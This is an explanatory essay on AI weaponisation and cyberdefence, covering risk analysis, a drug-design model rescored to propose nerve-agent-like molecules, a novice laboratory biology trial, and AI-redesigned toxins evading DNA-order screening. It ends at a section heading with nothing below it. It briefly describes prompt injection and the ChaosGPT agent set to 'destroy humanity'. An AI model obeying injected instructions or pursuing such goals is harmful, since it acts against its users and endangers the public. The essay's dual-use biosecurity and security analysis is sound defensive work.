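# Weaponisation of AI and the role of cyberdefence in limiting its misuse

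## What weaponising AI means and why cyberdefence was proposed as a remedy

Weaponisation of artificial intelligence (AI) means using AI to develop a weapon or carry out an attack, or making it a working part of a weapon. Cyberdefence means protecting computers and networks by finding and fixing software flaws, detecting and containing intruders, and recovering from damage. It is relevant to weaponised AI because many attacks with AI are carried out through computers, and because an AI model is a set of files that someone can steal or tamper with.

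Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that cyberdefence could lower the most extreme risks from AI. They wrote for fellow machine-learning researchers who wanted to know whether their work would make future systems safer. Most of the danger was hypothetical at the time. By February 2026, AI companies had found malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by independent experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

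### Three forms of weaponisation

AI can help people make a weapon without being part of it. In 2022, a drug-design model generated thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents after researchers set it to search for toxic molecules. The weapon itself would still be a poison or a pathogen, and someone would have to obtain the materials, make it and release it. Cyberdefence helps mainly at the start, by keeping the model and its data from people who would misuse them.

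AI can also carry out the attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two versions of this, "uplift" and "autonomy". In uplift, a human attacker stays in charge and AI lowers the skill the attack requires. (As a measure, uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools otherwise available.) In autonomy, the AI runs the attack from the first survey of the target to the final objective. This requires an agent, an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human help.

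AI can also be built into the weapon itself, as in a drone that picks its own target. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) cite simulated dogfights in 2020 in which an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. Cyberdefence matters for these weapons because an attacker who breaks into the software may be able to aim them.

Weaponisation overlaps with misuse, which is harm that a person or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause. A fraudster who clones a voice misuses AI, though few people would call the clone a weapon. An automated retaliation system that mistakes a technical fault for an attack and fires back is a weapon, but the harm it causes is accidental. Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by cause: intentional (malicious use), accidental (an organisation's blunders), structural (competitive pressure on companies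 and states) and internal (a "rogue" AI that escapes human control). Bengio and colleagues use three broader categories, which are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They count loss of control as a malfunction, and define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Agents make the sorting harder. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, an open-source project turned it into an agent, ChaosGPT, with the instruction to "destroy humanity". The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons, sent some tweets and got no further. It chose its own steps, but a person had set the goal, so this was attempted misuse. Prompt injection is a less obvious case. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that somebody else's agent will read, and the agent then acts against its user's wishes. The attacker,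 rather than the user, has misused the agent.

Whether an attack comes from a criminal, a faulty program or a self-directed AI determines who is to blame and which safeguards can help. A developer can train a model to refuse a criminal's request, for instance, but a refusal does little about a system that malfunctions. The source matters less to the owner of a network under attack, because a fix to a server works the same against all three.

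### The argument takes shape, 2018 to 2022

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) preceded Hendrycks and Mazeika's work and reported the findings of an Oxford workshop and follow-up research. It defines malicious use loosely, as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and excludes accidents. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could mount them against more targets, and to make new kinds of attack possible. Their clearest example is fraudulent email. A criminal could send a crude message to a million people or study one victim and write something convincing, and AI would weaken this trade-off between scale and effect. They advised AI researchers to borrow practices from computer security, including red teaming, in which people attack a system to find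 its weaknesses before an enemy does. They reached no firm conclusion on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

Three years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed machine learning for cybersecurity as a research problem in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They argued that security works by making attacks difficult, and that it may stop working if attackers gain many options that take almost no effort. Hacking required specialised skill in 2021, but a model tuned for hacking might remove much of that barrier. They called the severity of the risk speculative and added that there was very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity.

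The 2022 paper lists weaponisation first among eight speculative hazards from advanced AI, which also include deception and power-seeking by AI systems. The paper is about existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, and it describes weaponisation as an "on-ramp" to worse outcomes. For example, if the country with the most intelligent AI gains a strategic advantage, other countries will find it hard not to build AI weapons of their own, and an accident in an automated retaliation system could then quickly escalate into a major war.

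The other way does not require an arms race. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that even if researchers had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and every superpower had agreed to build no destructive AI, a single irrational or malevolent actor with access to a powerful system would be enough to cause harm on a massive scale. The risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each of *n* people who hold a dangerous tool has an independent chance *q* of using it for mass harm in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at one in ten thousand, that chance is about 1 per cent for a hundred holders and about 63 per cent for ten thousand. These figures are invented, and wanting to do harm is far from succeeding at it, but the chance rises with the number of holders for any *q* above zero. As an example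 of people who would do such harm, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people, with the aim of bringing about the end of the world.

Copying might make *n* large. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs rare materials and industrial plant, both of which are hard to hide. The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run it. According to the 2022 paper, the spread of a stolen system "could just be a matter of copy and pasting". This perhaps slightly understates the difficulty, since a large model needs a lot of hardware. Still, many organisations own or rent such hardware for innocent purposes, so the need for it is a much weaker barrier than the need for enriched uranium.

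### Three reasons for cyberdefence

From this picture Hendrycks and Mazeika draw three reasons to improve computer security with machine learning.

The first is theft. Developers may keep powerful AI on private computers. If those computers are insecure, an intruder could steal the AI and distribute it widely, which is dangerous if the AI is easy to use for destruction. Securing the developer's computers helps keep the number of holders small, but it has no effect if a developer publishes the weights or a hostile state trains a comparable model itself.

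The second is hijacking. An AI system that hackers can take over is unsafe, however well its makers trained it, because they can direct it towards harm. Models run alongside ordinary software that has ordinary flaws, and some control physical machinery. Prompt injection has since added a route that requires no break-in, because the hostile text is in material the agent reads as part of its normal work.

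The third reason involves the longest chain of events. Cyberattacks could take down national infrastructure such as power grids, and large, reliable, automated attacks could cause political turbulence and conflict between great powers. Such conflict pushes countries to search "the darkest corners of technology" for devastating weapons, including weaponised AI. Better defence would act early in this chain by reducing the incentive to start cyberwarfare.

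The evidence for this chain of events is limited. For the threat to power grids, the 2022 paper cites a study of the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which mostly knocked websites and online services offline. The later *Overview* has a better example. In 2015 a Russian military unit hacked the Ukrainian grid and cut off power to more than 200,000 people. The outage lasted several hours in a region already at war, and no conflict between great powers followed. No cyberattack has yet led to every step in the chain, and even if each step is conceivable, that doesn't show that AI makes the whole sequence likely. Hendrycks and colleagues do strengthen the middle of the chain by adding that if AI helps attackers hide who they are, a victim may retaliate against the wrong party and so widen the conflict.

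The theft and hijacking arguments support good computer security of any kind, with or without machine learning. The case for using machine learning in particular rests on practicality and the expectation that attacks will become automated. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave a dozen research problems one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and warned that the ratings were rough. Cyberdefence received three dots for neglectedness and was the only problem with three for tractability, but it got two for importance, below detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems and research on honest AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika said that none of their proposed research areas would decisively solve weaponisation, but that cyberdefence lowers its probability and severity.

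### How a flaw gets fixed and how an intrusion unfolds

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an attacker can use. It usually begins as a programming mistake that goes unnoticed when the product ships. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes defenders and attackers as racing to find the same flaws, and much depends on who finds them first. A well-meaning finder tells the maker privately and gives it time to respond, which is known as responsible disclosure. An attacker keeps the flaw secret and builds an exploit, a working method of using it. A flaw that attackers can use before any fix exists is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to deal with it.

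The maker then writes and publishes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The danger often rises at this point, because publication reveals the flaw and its rough location to everyone, while the patch protects only those who install it. Some owners install it within hours, but others wait for months because an update might break a machine that has to keep running, or because the manufacturer no longer supports the system. AI may greatly speed up finding flaws and writing fixes without shortening this delay much, since it comes from budgets, staffing and the fear of an outage.

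An unpatched flaw gives an attacker a way in, but entry is only one stage of an intrusion. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, learning what systems the target runs and who works there. They then get in through a vulnerability, a stolen password or a message that tricks an employee. At first they usually control one unimportant machine with few rights, so they try to gain more rights and move across the network towards something valuable. They then carry out their objective, which may be to copy data, lock files for ransom or sabotage equipment.

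This sequence helps the defender. Every stage after entry leaves traces, and noticing any of them in time can end the attack, although people often call defence the harder job because an attacker needs only one way in. Network monitoring depends on the time between stages. An AI agent that goes from entry to objective in minutes removes much of that time, even if it does nothing a skilled person could not do, so defenders have to react at a similar speed.

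### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika take from general risk analysis a formula that helps to show what each kind of protection does:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and the term covers both how severe and how common it is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is susceptibility to damage, which is broader than the software sense of the word. The multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the formula is not meant for calculating a probability. The paper's example is a chemical plant, whose owners can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, or vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

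A criminal group might use a commercial AI model to break into a hospital and lock its patient records for ransom. The developer's safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans, reduce the hazard because fewer capable attackers get the model's help. Patches reduce vulnerability because the same group with the same model finds fewer ways in. Network monitoring reduces exposure, since an alarm that ends the intrusion within the hour leaves far fewer records within the group's reach than one that comes after a month. A longer version of the formula divides the product of these three factors by the ability to cope, which for the hospital means offline backups and staff who can work on paper for a week. Hendrycks and Mazeika added that term with loss of control over AI in mind, where the ability to cope may be zero and the risk then grows without limit. The ability to cope with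 a cyberattack can be well above zero, as it was for the Ukrainian engineers who restored power within hours.

The same paper's measure of reliability shows how automation makes the hospital harder to defend. A safeguard that works with probability *p* has *k* "nines" of reliability, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 90 per cent is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. If a defence stops each attempted intrusion with probability *p*, an average of *N* × 10⁻ᵏ out of *N* attempts succeed. At two nines, a hundred attempts produce one successful intrusion on average, and ten thousand produce a hundred. To reduce that hundred to one, the hospital needs four nines. Each tenfold rise in attempts therefore requires one more nine to keep the number of successful intrusions the same, even if the attempts are no cleverer.

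The equation works less well when the hazard is a person, because criminal groups, unlike gas leaks, tend to seek out poorly protected targets. A hospital that patches promptly may lower its own risk but divert attackers to another hospital, so one defender's gain is not necessarily a gain for all. Safeguards on the model are less prone to this problem because they act on the attackers, but only on those who depend on that developer's model.

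### Only "clearly defensive" tools

Hendrycks and Mazeika limited their proposal to methods that are "clearly defensive and not easily repurposed into offensive techniques". This includes threat detectors but excludes automated penetration testers, which are programs that attack a system to reveal its weak points. The concern goes back to Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, who thought offensive and defensive security might become less closely linked in future, so that work on attack would no longer automatically help defence.

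The condition is easy to apply to AI that is clearly defensive or clearly offensive, but harder to apply to AI that searches for flaws, which falls between the two. The 2021 list of useful research includes AI that analyses code, detects vulnerabilities and applies patches. The 2022 paper's examples of advanced work include intrusion detection, firewall design and malware detection, but not finding flaws. Attackers and defenders can use the same program to find a flaw, and they differ only in what they do next. Read strictly, the condition would stop defenders from using AI to find vulnerabilities early, when a single fix can do the most good.

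By 2026 some researchers rejected the rule outright. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes building offensive agents and controlling them in three ways: releasing them in stages according to measured ability, confining them to audited environments, and using them to train or supervise agents that can only defend, which developers could then release safely. An attacking agent would find and confirm flaws inside the confined environment, and its results would become suggested patches and tests. The plan depends on the confinement holding, because an agent that can hack well is the sort of model whose theft Hendrycks and Mazeika feared. It therefore relies on the security it is meant to improve. However, a general model that becomes good at writing code will probably also become good at finding flaws in it, even if nobody intends to build a weapon.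 If so, the rule restrains the defenders who follow it and leaves attackers with whatever the general models can do. That seems the stronger consideration, at least for finding flaws, though it is weaker for tools that exploit them at scale.

The dispute concerns the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Hendrycks and colleagues called the balance for AI in cybersecurity unclear in 2023, and it may vary between organisations. The policy paper *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes "trailing-edge organisations", under-resourced bodies with old systems that face attackers with AI but cannot absorb AI defences themselves. Even with the same models on the market, the balance could favour defence at a large software company and offence at a small hospital that runs the company's products.

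## Chemical and biological weapons: drug-design models, laboratory trials and DNA-order screening

Drug companies use toxicity-prediction models to discard harmful candidates before anyone makes them. In 2021 a small American company showed how easily the same kind of model can help in a search for poisons.

### A drug-design model with its scoring reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it received an invitation in 2020 to speak at the Spiez CONVERGENCE conference about how people might misuse its kind of software. The conference takes place in Switzerland every two years and examines how new science affects the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Sean Ekins, the company's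 chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to test such misuse themselves on a computer.

Their program, MegaSyn, is a generative model, so it proposes new molecules instead of picking them from a catalogue. Other models score each proposal, and the program searches in the direction of higher scores. Normally, a molecule gains points for acting on a disease target and loses points for predicted toxicity. Urbina and Ekins changed the penalty for toxicity into a reward and pointed the search towards molecules resembling a well-known nerve agent. The rest of the procedure was the company's normal work. It had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as the nerve agent, since such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease.

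The program ran for less than six hours on a 2015 Mac and produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. These included the nerve agent itself, though nobody had entered its exact structure, and other known chemical warfare agents. The scoring models rated many of the new molecules as more toxic than the nerve agent.

In an appendix to their 2022 risk paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika cite this study for the claim that AlphaFold "has discovered new chemical weapons". AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had no part in the experiment. The paper's main text correctly refers to drug discovery with machine learning. "Discovered" is also too strong a word for a list of predictions.

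### From a list of molecules to a weapon

The team did not make or test any of the molecules, or check whether a chemist could make them. The toxicity figures came from a model trained on data about pesticides, pollutants and drugs, and the new molecules lay well outside that range. Predictions tend to be least reliable there, so some of the 40,000 may be fairly harmless. Others may be impossible to produce. The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a model built for therapy, but not whether any particular structure is toxic.

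A weapon also requires someone to obtain the ingredients, make enough of the agent without being killed by it, keep it from degrading and spread it among people. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who works on biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology readily helped people develop weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

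Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) raised a more practical objection in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. They argued that an attacker would find it easier to make an old agent than a new one, because chemists already know how to make the traditional agents and part of this knowledge is in print. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway fits this view, since the cult used a nerve agent known for decades. Most of Brackmann's group worked at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that co-organises the conference, and one had co-written the company's article.

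Brackmann and colleagues added that an AI-designed agent would still legally be a chemical weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including new ones. However, the treaty's verification measures rely on lists of named chemicals, and according to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), many of the compounds that repurposed drug-discovery systems can generate are on no regulatory watchlist. A new molecule can therefore be banned under the treaty but missing from the lists that inspectors use.

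How much the experiment matters depends on who repeats it. A group without chemists would gain very little from 40,000 structures it cannot make, but a state with chemists, a plant and a testing programme could save significant time by starting from a better list. The company tested neither case, so any figure for how much either would gain is a guess.

The company's proposals for reducing the danger resemble computer security measures. It suggested letting outsiders use such models only through an interface on the developer's servers, vetting users before they get access, and limiting how many molecules a user can generate at once. These measures could work for a commercial product such as MegaSyn, but they do much less about open-weight tools, which anyone can download and run. Most biological AI tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report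 also notes that some of the capabilities that could help to develop biological weapons also help medical research, so it is difficult to restrict them without hampering that research.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The concern with language models is that they might give a beginner some of a trained scientist's knowledge by explaining a laboratory procedure, answering follow-up questions and suggesting what went wrong. By 2025, the best models were already outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but these tests do not measure whether a beginner with a chatbot can do the laboratory work.

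*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers normally use to block dangerous questions, so a poor result could not be due to those filters.

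The participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a published genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

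The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

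The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers and the outside experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected much higher completion rates and a clear advantage for AI.

| Completion of the three central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Rate the surveyed experts and forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
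| Rate the participants achieved | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was planned for success rates of 19 and 40 per cent, so it had too few participants to detect a difference reliably at rates near 6 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the internet group's success rate, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

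The AI group did modestly better on the other measures. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group had completed each step, except the last step of DNA assembly.

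To get more from sparse data, Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences between tasks and between people. It estimates that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the factor is above one. The team added this analysis after low completion rates had undermined the main one, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. It still suggests that, for beginners using mid-2025 models under these conditions, AI is unlikely to raise the chance of success on a task by a factor of more than about 2.6.

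The estimate also cannot be multiplied along a chain of tasks. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give a factor of about 2.9, but the same model estimates a gain of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the three central tasks together. Chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often proposed the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, so the AI group sent in its first requests sooner but did not ask for the right things more often.

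Access to a capable model also did not guarantee useful help. Heavy users of the models did no better in cell culture than light users, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to assess. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

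### Why the trial does not settle the matter

Some of the trial's conditions made the work harder than a real attempt would be, and others made it easier. The laboratory was fully equipped, the researchers had simplified the DNA assembly, and nobody had to obtain restricted materials or set up a workspace. The participants also completed separate tasks and never had to connect them into one project. Even the five people who succeeded with the internet alone had therefore not shown that they could build a virus on their own.

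Other conditions probably made AI look weaker than it could be. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, could consult them only during sessions, and had no software linking the models to laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

The models have also changed since the trial. GPT-5 reached the participants only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end, and no models from 2026 were tested. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology-specific systems that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, a task the trial's chatbots did badly. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. But models also scored well in 2025, and only four of the 77 people finished. *The LLM Mirage* makes a similar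 criticism of a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, because a model can answer detailed questions about chemical precursors without being able to design a workable way of making or delivering anything. Better scores in 2026 are a reason to repeat the trial, but they cannot replace it.

A trial of undergraduates also cannot measure how AI might help experts by saving them time or widening the range of their projects. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer, ask a sharper question and fit a good suggestion into work already under way. Hong and colleagues offer this as one reason why beginners gained little from models that do well on tests written by and for specialists. Specialists also start with much more skill. Brackmann and colleagues recount how, in 2020, researchers in Switzerland had a reconstructed coronavirus to work with 33 days after its genetic data became public.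 They add that rebuilding a pathogen becomes a serious concern only once it is easier than obtaining a natural sample, or if somebody wants to alter it.

There is little other public laboratory evidence. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic in 2025, as rare and either short or very small, with ten participants or fewer. Developers have therefore had little such evidence to support their judgements about the biological risk of their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes part of the uncertainty to the technical and legal difficulty of these studies. Two funders of the trial, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by AI developers), each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

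### A zero-day in DNA-order screening

A biological design on a computer has to become a physical molecule before it can hurt anyone. The designer usually orders the DNA from a synthesis company and puts it into cells, which make the protein. Many companies screen these orders. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, they compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fulfil, delay or reject the order.

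The comparison depends on resemblance, which AI can reduce. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Protein-design programs can generate a different chain that should fold into the same shape. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a bioscientist on his team, wondered whether a toxin redesigned this way would get past the screening. They began looking into the question late in 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity.

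Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source programs to generate variants of proteins of concern and ran the matching DNA sequences through the screening tools that synthesis companies use. They also estimated by computer how likely each variant was to keep its original function, because missing a toxin that no longer works poses no danger. The screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, most of the thousands of versions of a single toxin tested in the first experiment might have evaded screening. This was a simulation, so it did not show how many versions would actually have been poisonous.

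Horvitz and his colleagues treated the finding as a zero-day and kept it confidential until a fix was in place. For ten months they worked privately with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They also borrowed red-teaming from computer security, with some people playing the attacker and others the defender through repeated rounds of testing, evasion and improved detection. This work produced changes to the screening software, which the team calls patches and distributed to synthesis companies worldwide. *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, after the companies had widely adopted the fix.

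Wittmann and colleagues report that the screening tools were unreliable at detecting redesigned sequences before they were patched. The patches "greatly" improved detection of the variants more likely to keep a function like that of the natural protein. Those variants matter most, but their likely function is itself a prediction, so a variant wrongly ranked as harmless could still pass.

The fix also applies to disguised versions of known dangerous proteins. An expert reaction collected by the Science Media Centre warned that predicting which entirely new synthetic proteins might be harmful is a harder problem. A wholly new toxin is not a variant of a known one. Horvitz expects further weaknesses to appear and notes that people could misuse AI to engineer biology in areas beyond proteins.

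The comparison with a software patch is good, but the change is more like an antivirus update than a bug repair, because it fixes a filter and leaves the threat in place. The design programs are still free to download, and the human body is as vulnerable to toxins as before. The update helps only with orders that go through providers that screen and have installed it.

That difference shaped what the team published. Software researchers commonly release technical details once a patch is out, partly so that others can check the work. Horvitz and his colleagues consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that researchers could reproduce and extend the study, while others stressed restraint. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team compromised by sorting the data and code into tiers by hazard and giving them to the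 International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

Researchers who want the material must give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides and name successors in case it closes, and the team gave it an endowment to run the programme permanently. Horvitz believes that this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement. The arrangement is a form of trusted access, which gives vetted people what the public does not get. The usual weakness of trusted access is that its safety depends on the vetting and on the security of the computers that hold the files.

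### Screening rules and benchtop machines

A patch helps only if the provider screens orders, and in most cases the law has not required it to. The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Industry standards followed, and the government revised its guidance in 2023. An executive order that year then led to a stronger rule, the framework of April 2024, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* summarises. Under it, anyone who accepted federal money for life-sciences research could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met the framework's requirements.

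On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, which left its future uncertain for more than a year. A newer federal policy now sets out a screening system for federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it workable. However, the policy does not cover private buyers without federal grants, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to have one.

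In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote on 2 October that the US standard would change on 13 October from screening sequences by resemblance to screening them by function. Providers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. This is a sensible response to the weakness that Wittmann and colleagues found, but it requires providers to solve a problem that the scientists commenting on that study regard as unsolved. When Ram wrote, the government had promised guidance on how to apply the standard but had not issued it.

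Only Congress can extend the screening duty to every provider. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene-synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, and would create a place to test biosecurity tools at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A narrower bill is before the House.

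An open letter of 3 June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), called for mandatory screening and for records that would let investigators trace an order. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as the protein designer David Baker and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. ChinaTalk observes that the burden of screening falls mainly on synthesis companies and costs AI developers little, which makes the AI executives' support less surprising. Industry support also extends beyond the AI companies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says that industry support for binding rules has helped give the policy momentum, but warns that companies could come to dominate their own regulation.

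Much of the market would fall outside the direct reach of a US law. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA-synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, and customers could order from wherever the rules are loosest. Hopkins is more hopeful because the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own rules, and many foreign companies might adopt screening without a treaty if they had to screen to sell to American customers.

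*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesis machines would screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent figure applies to the companies that screen, a provider chosen at random would refuse a dangerous order with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If refusals had no consequences, somebody who approached five providers would have about an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.72⁵) of finding at least one willing to fill the order.

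The calculation is crude, since companies differ greatly in size and the chances are not really independent, but it explains why reformers ask for two other things. One is record-keeping, because if a provider reports a refused order, each further attempt becomes a risk for the buyer. The other is what Joshua and colleagues call strategic ambiguity, meaning that public policies and disclosures should not let a malicious buyer work out which companies are lax, since the buyer would then need only one attempt.

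Because benchtop machines synthesise DNA in the customer's own laboratory, a user can go from an AI-generated design to a protein without an outside gatekeeper, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, told the magazine that the 2023 executive order encouraged equipment-makers to screen their customers much as synthesis companies might. The 2024 framework's conditions for federal funding covered the machines, and the 2030 coverage target includes their manufacturers. But a check on the buyer happens once, and a machine may run for years and change hands. Checking each sequence would require screening on the machine itself or through a connection to the manufacturer, and in both cases the software would run on equipment owned by the person it is meant to check.

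### What cyberdefence can do along a physical chain

Cyberdefence is most useful at the design stage, when designs are stored as files, and at the ordering stage, when DNA orders arrive as data. At the design stage, it can protect AI models, sensitive laboratory research data and restricted datasets such as the one at IBBIS. This protection is limited, though, because most biological AI tools are already public.

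Cyberdefence methods carry over well to DNA-order screening. Ten months of confidential work after the protein finding gave providers a fix before potential attackers had a description of the gap. Regular red-teaming can also find other failures that a check against a fixed list would miss. Synthesis companies need ordinary security too, because a customer check does little good if outsiders can take over customers' accounts, and knowing what triggers an alarm would help the people it is meant to stop.

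Like network defence, DNA-order screening can fail because of a single gap, but it has less room for error. ChinaTalk argues that a biosecurity system can work 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail catastrophically if a competent attacker finds a gap. How many failures are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. A single failure involving a dangerous pathogen that spreads between people could be very harmful, though the buyer would still have to turn the DNA into a working organism, and nearly all of the novices in the trial failed at that stage.

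Chemical weapons have no checkpoint as convenient as DNA screening. That screening does not apply to the nerve agents in the 2021 experiment, because small toxic molecules are not ordered as genetic sequences. The equivalent controls are lists of restricted chemicals, export licences and treaty inspections, which are largely the job of customs officers and inspectors.

Once the material exists, cyberdefence can contribute almost nothing, because a person working in a private laboratory, unlike a network intruder, passes through no system that the defender monitors. Police work, intelligence, equipment controls and suppliers who notice odd purchases can still detect them.

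Recovery also differs. An engineer can restore a server from a backup, but people who have inhaled a nerve agent need treatment within minutes, and a population exposed to a new pathogen needs diagnosis, isolation and vaccines. All of this falls under the ability to cope in the longer form of the risk equation, and most of it depends on medicine and public health.

Brackmann and colleagues describe how companies began work on COVID-19 vaccines shortly after the virus's genetic sequence was published, because DNA synthesis meant they no longer had to wait for a physical sample. Screening that delayed or priced out legitimate laboratories would slow the next such response. For this reason, Sentinel Bio's conditions for 2030 include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers as well as targets for stopping dangerous orders.

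## Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

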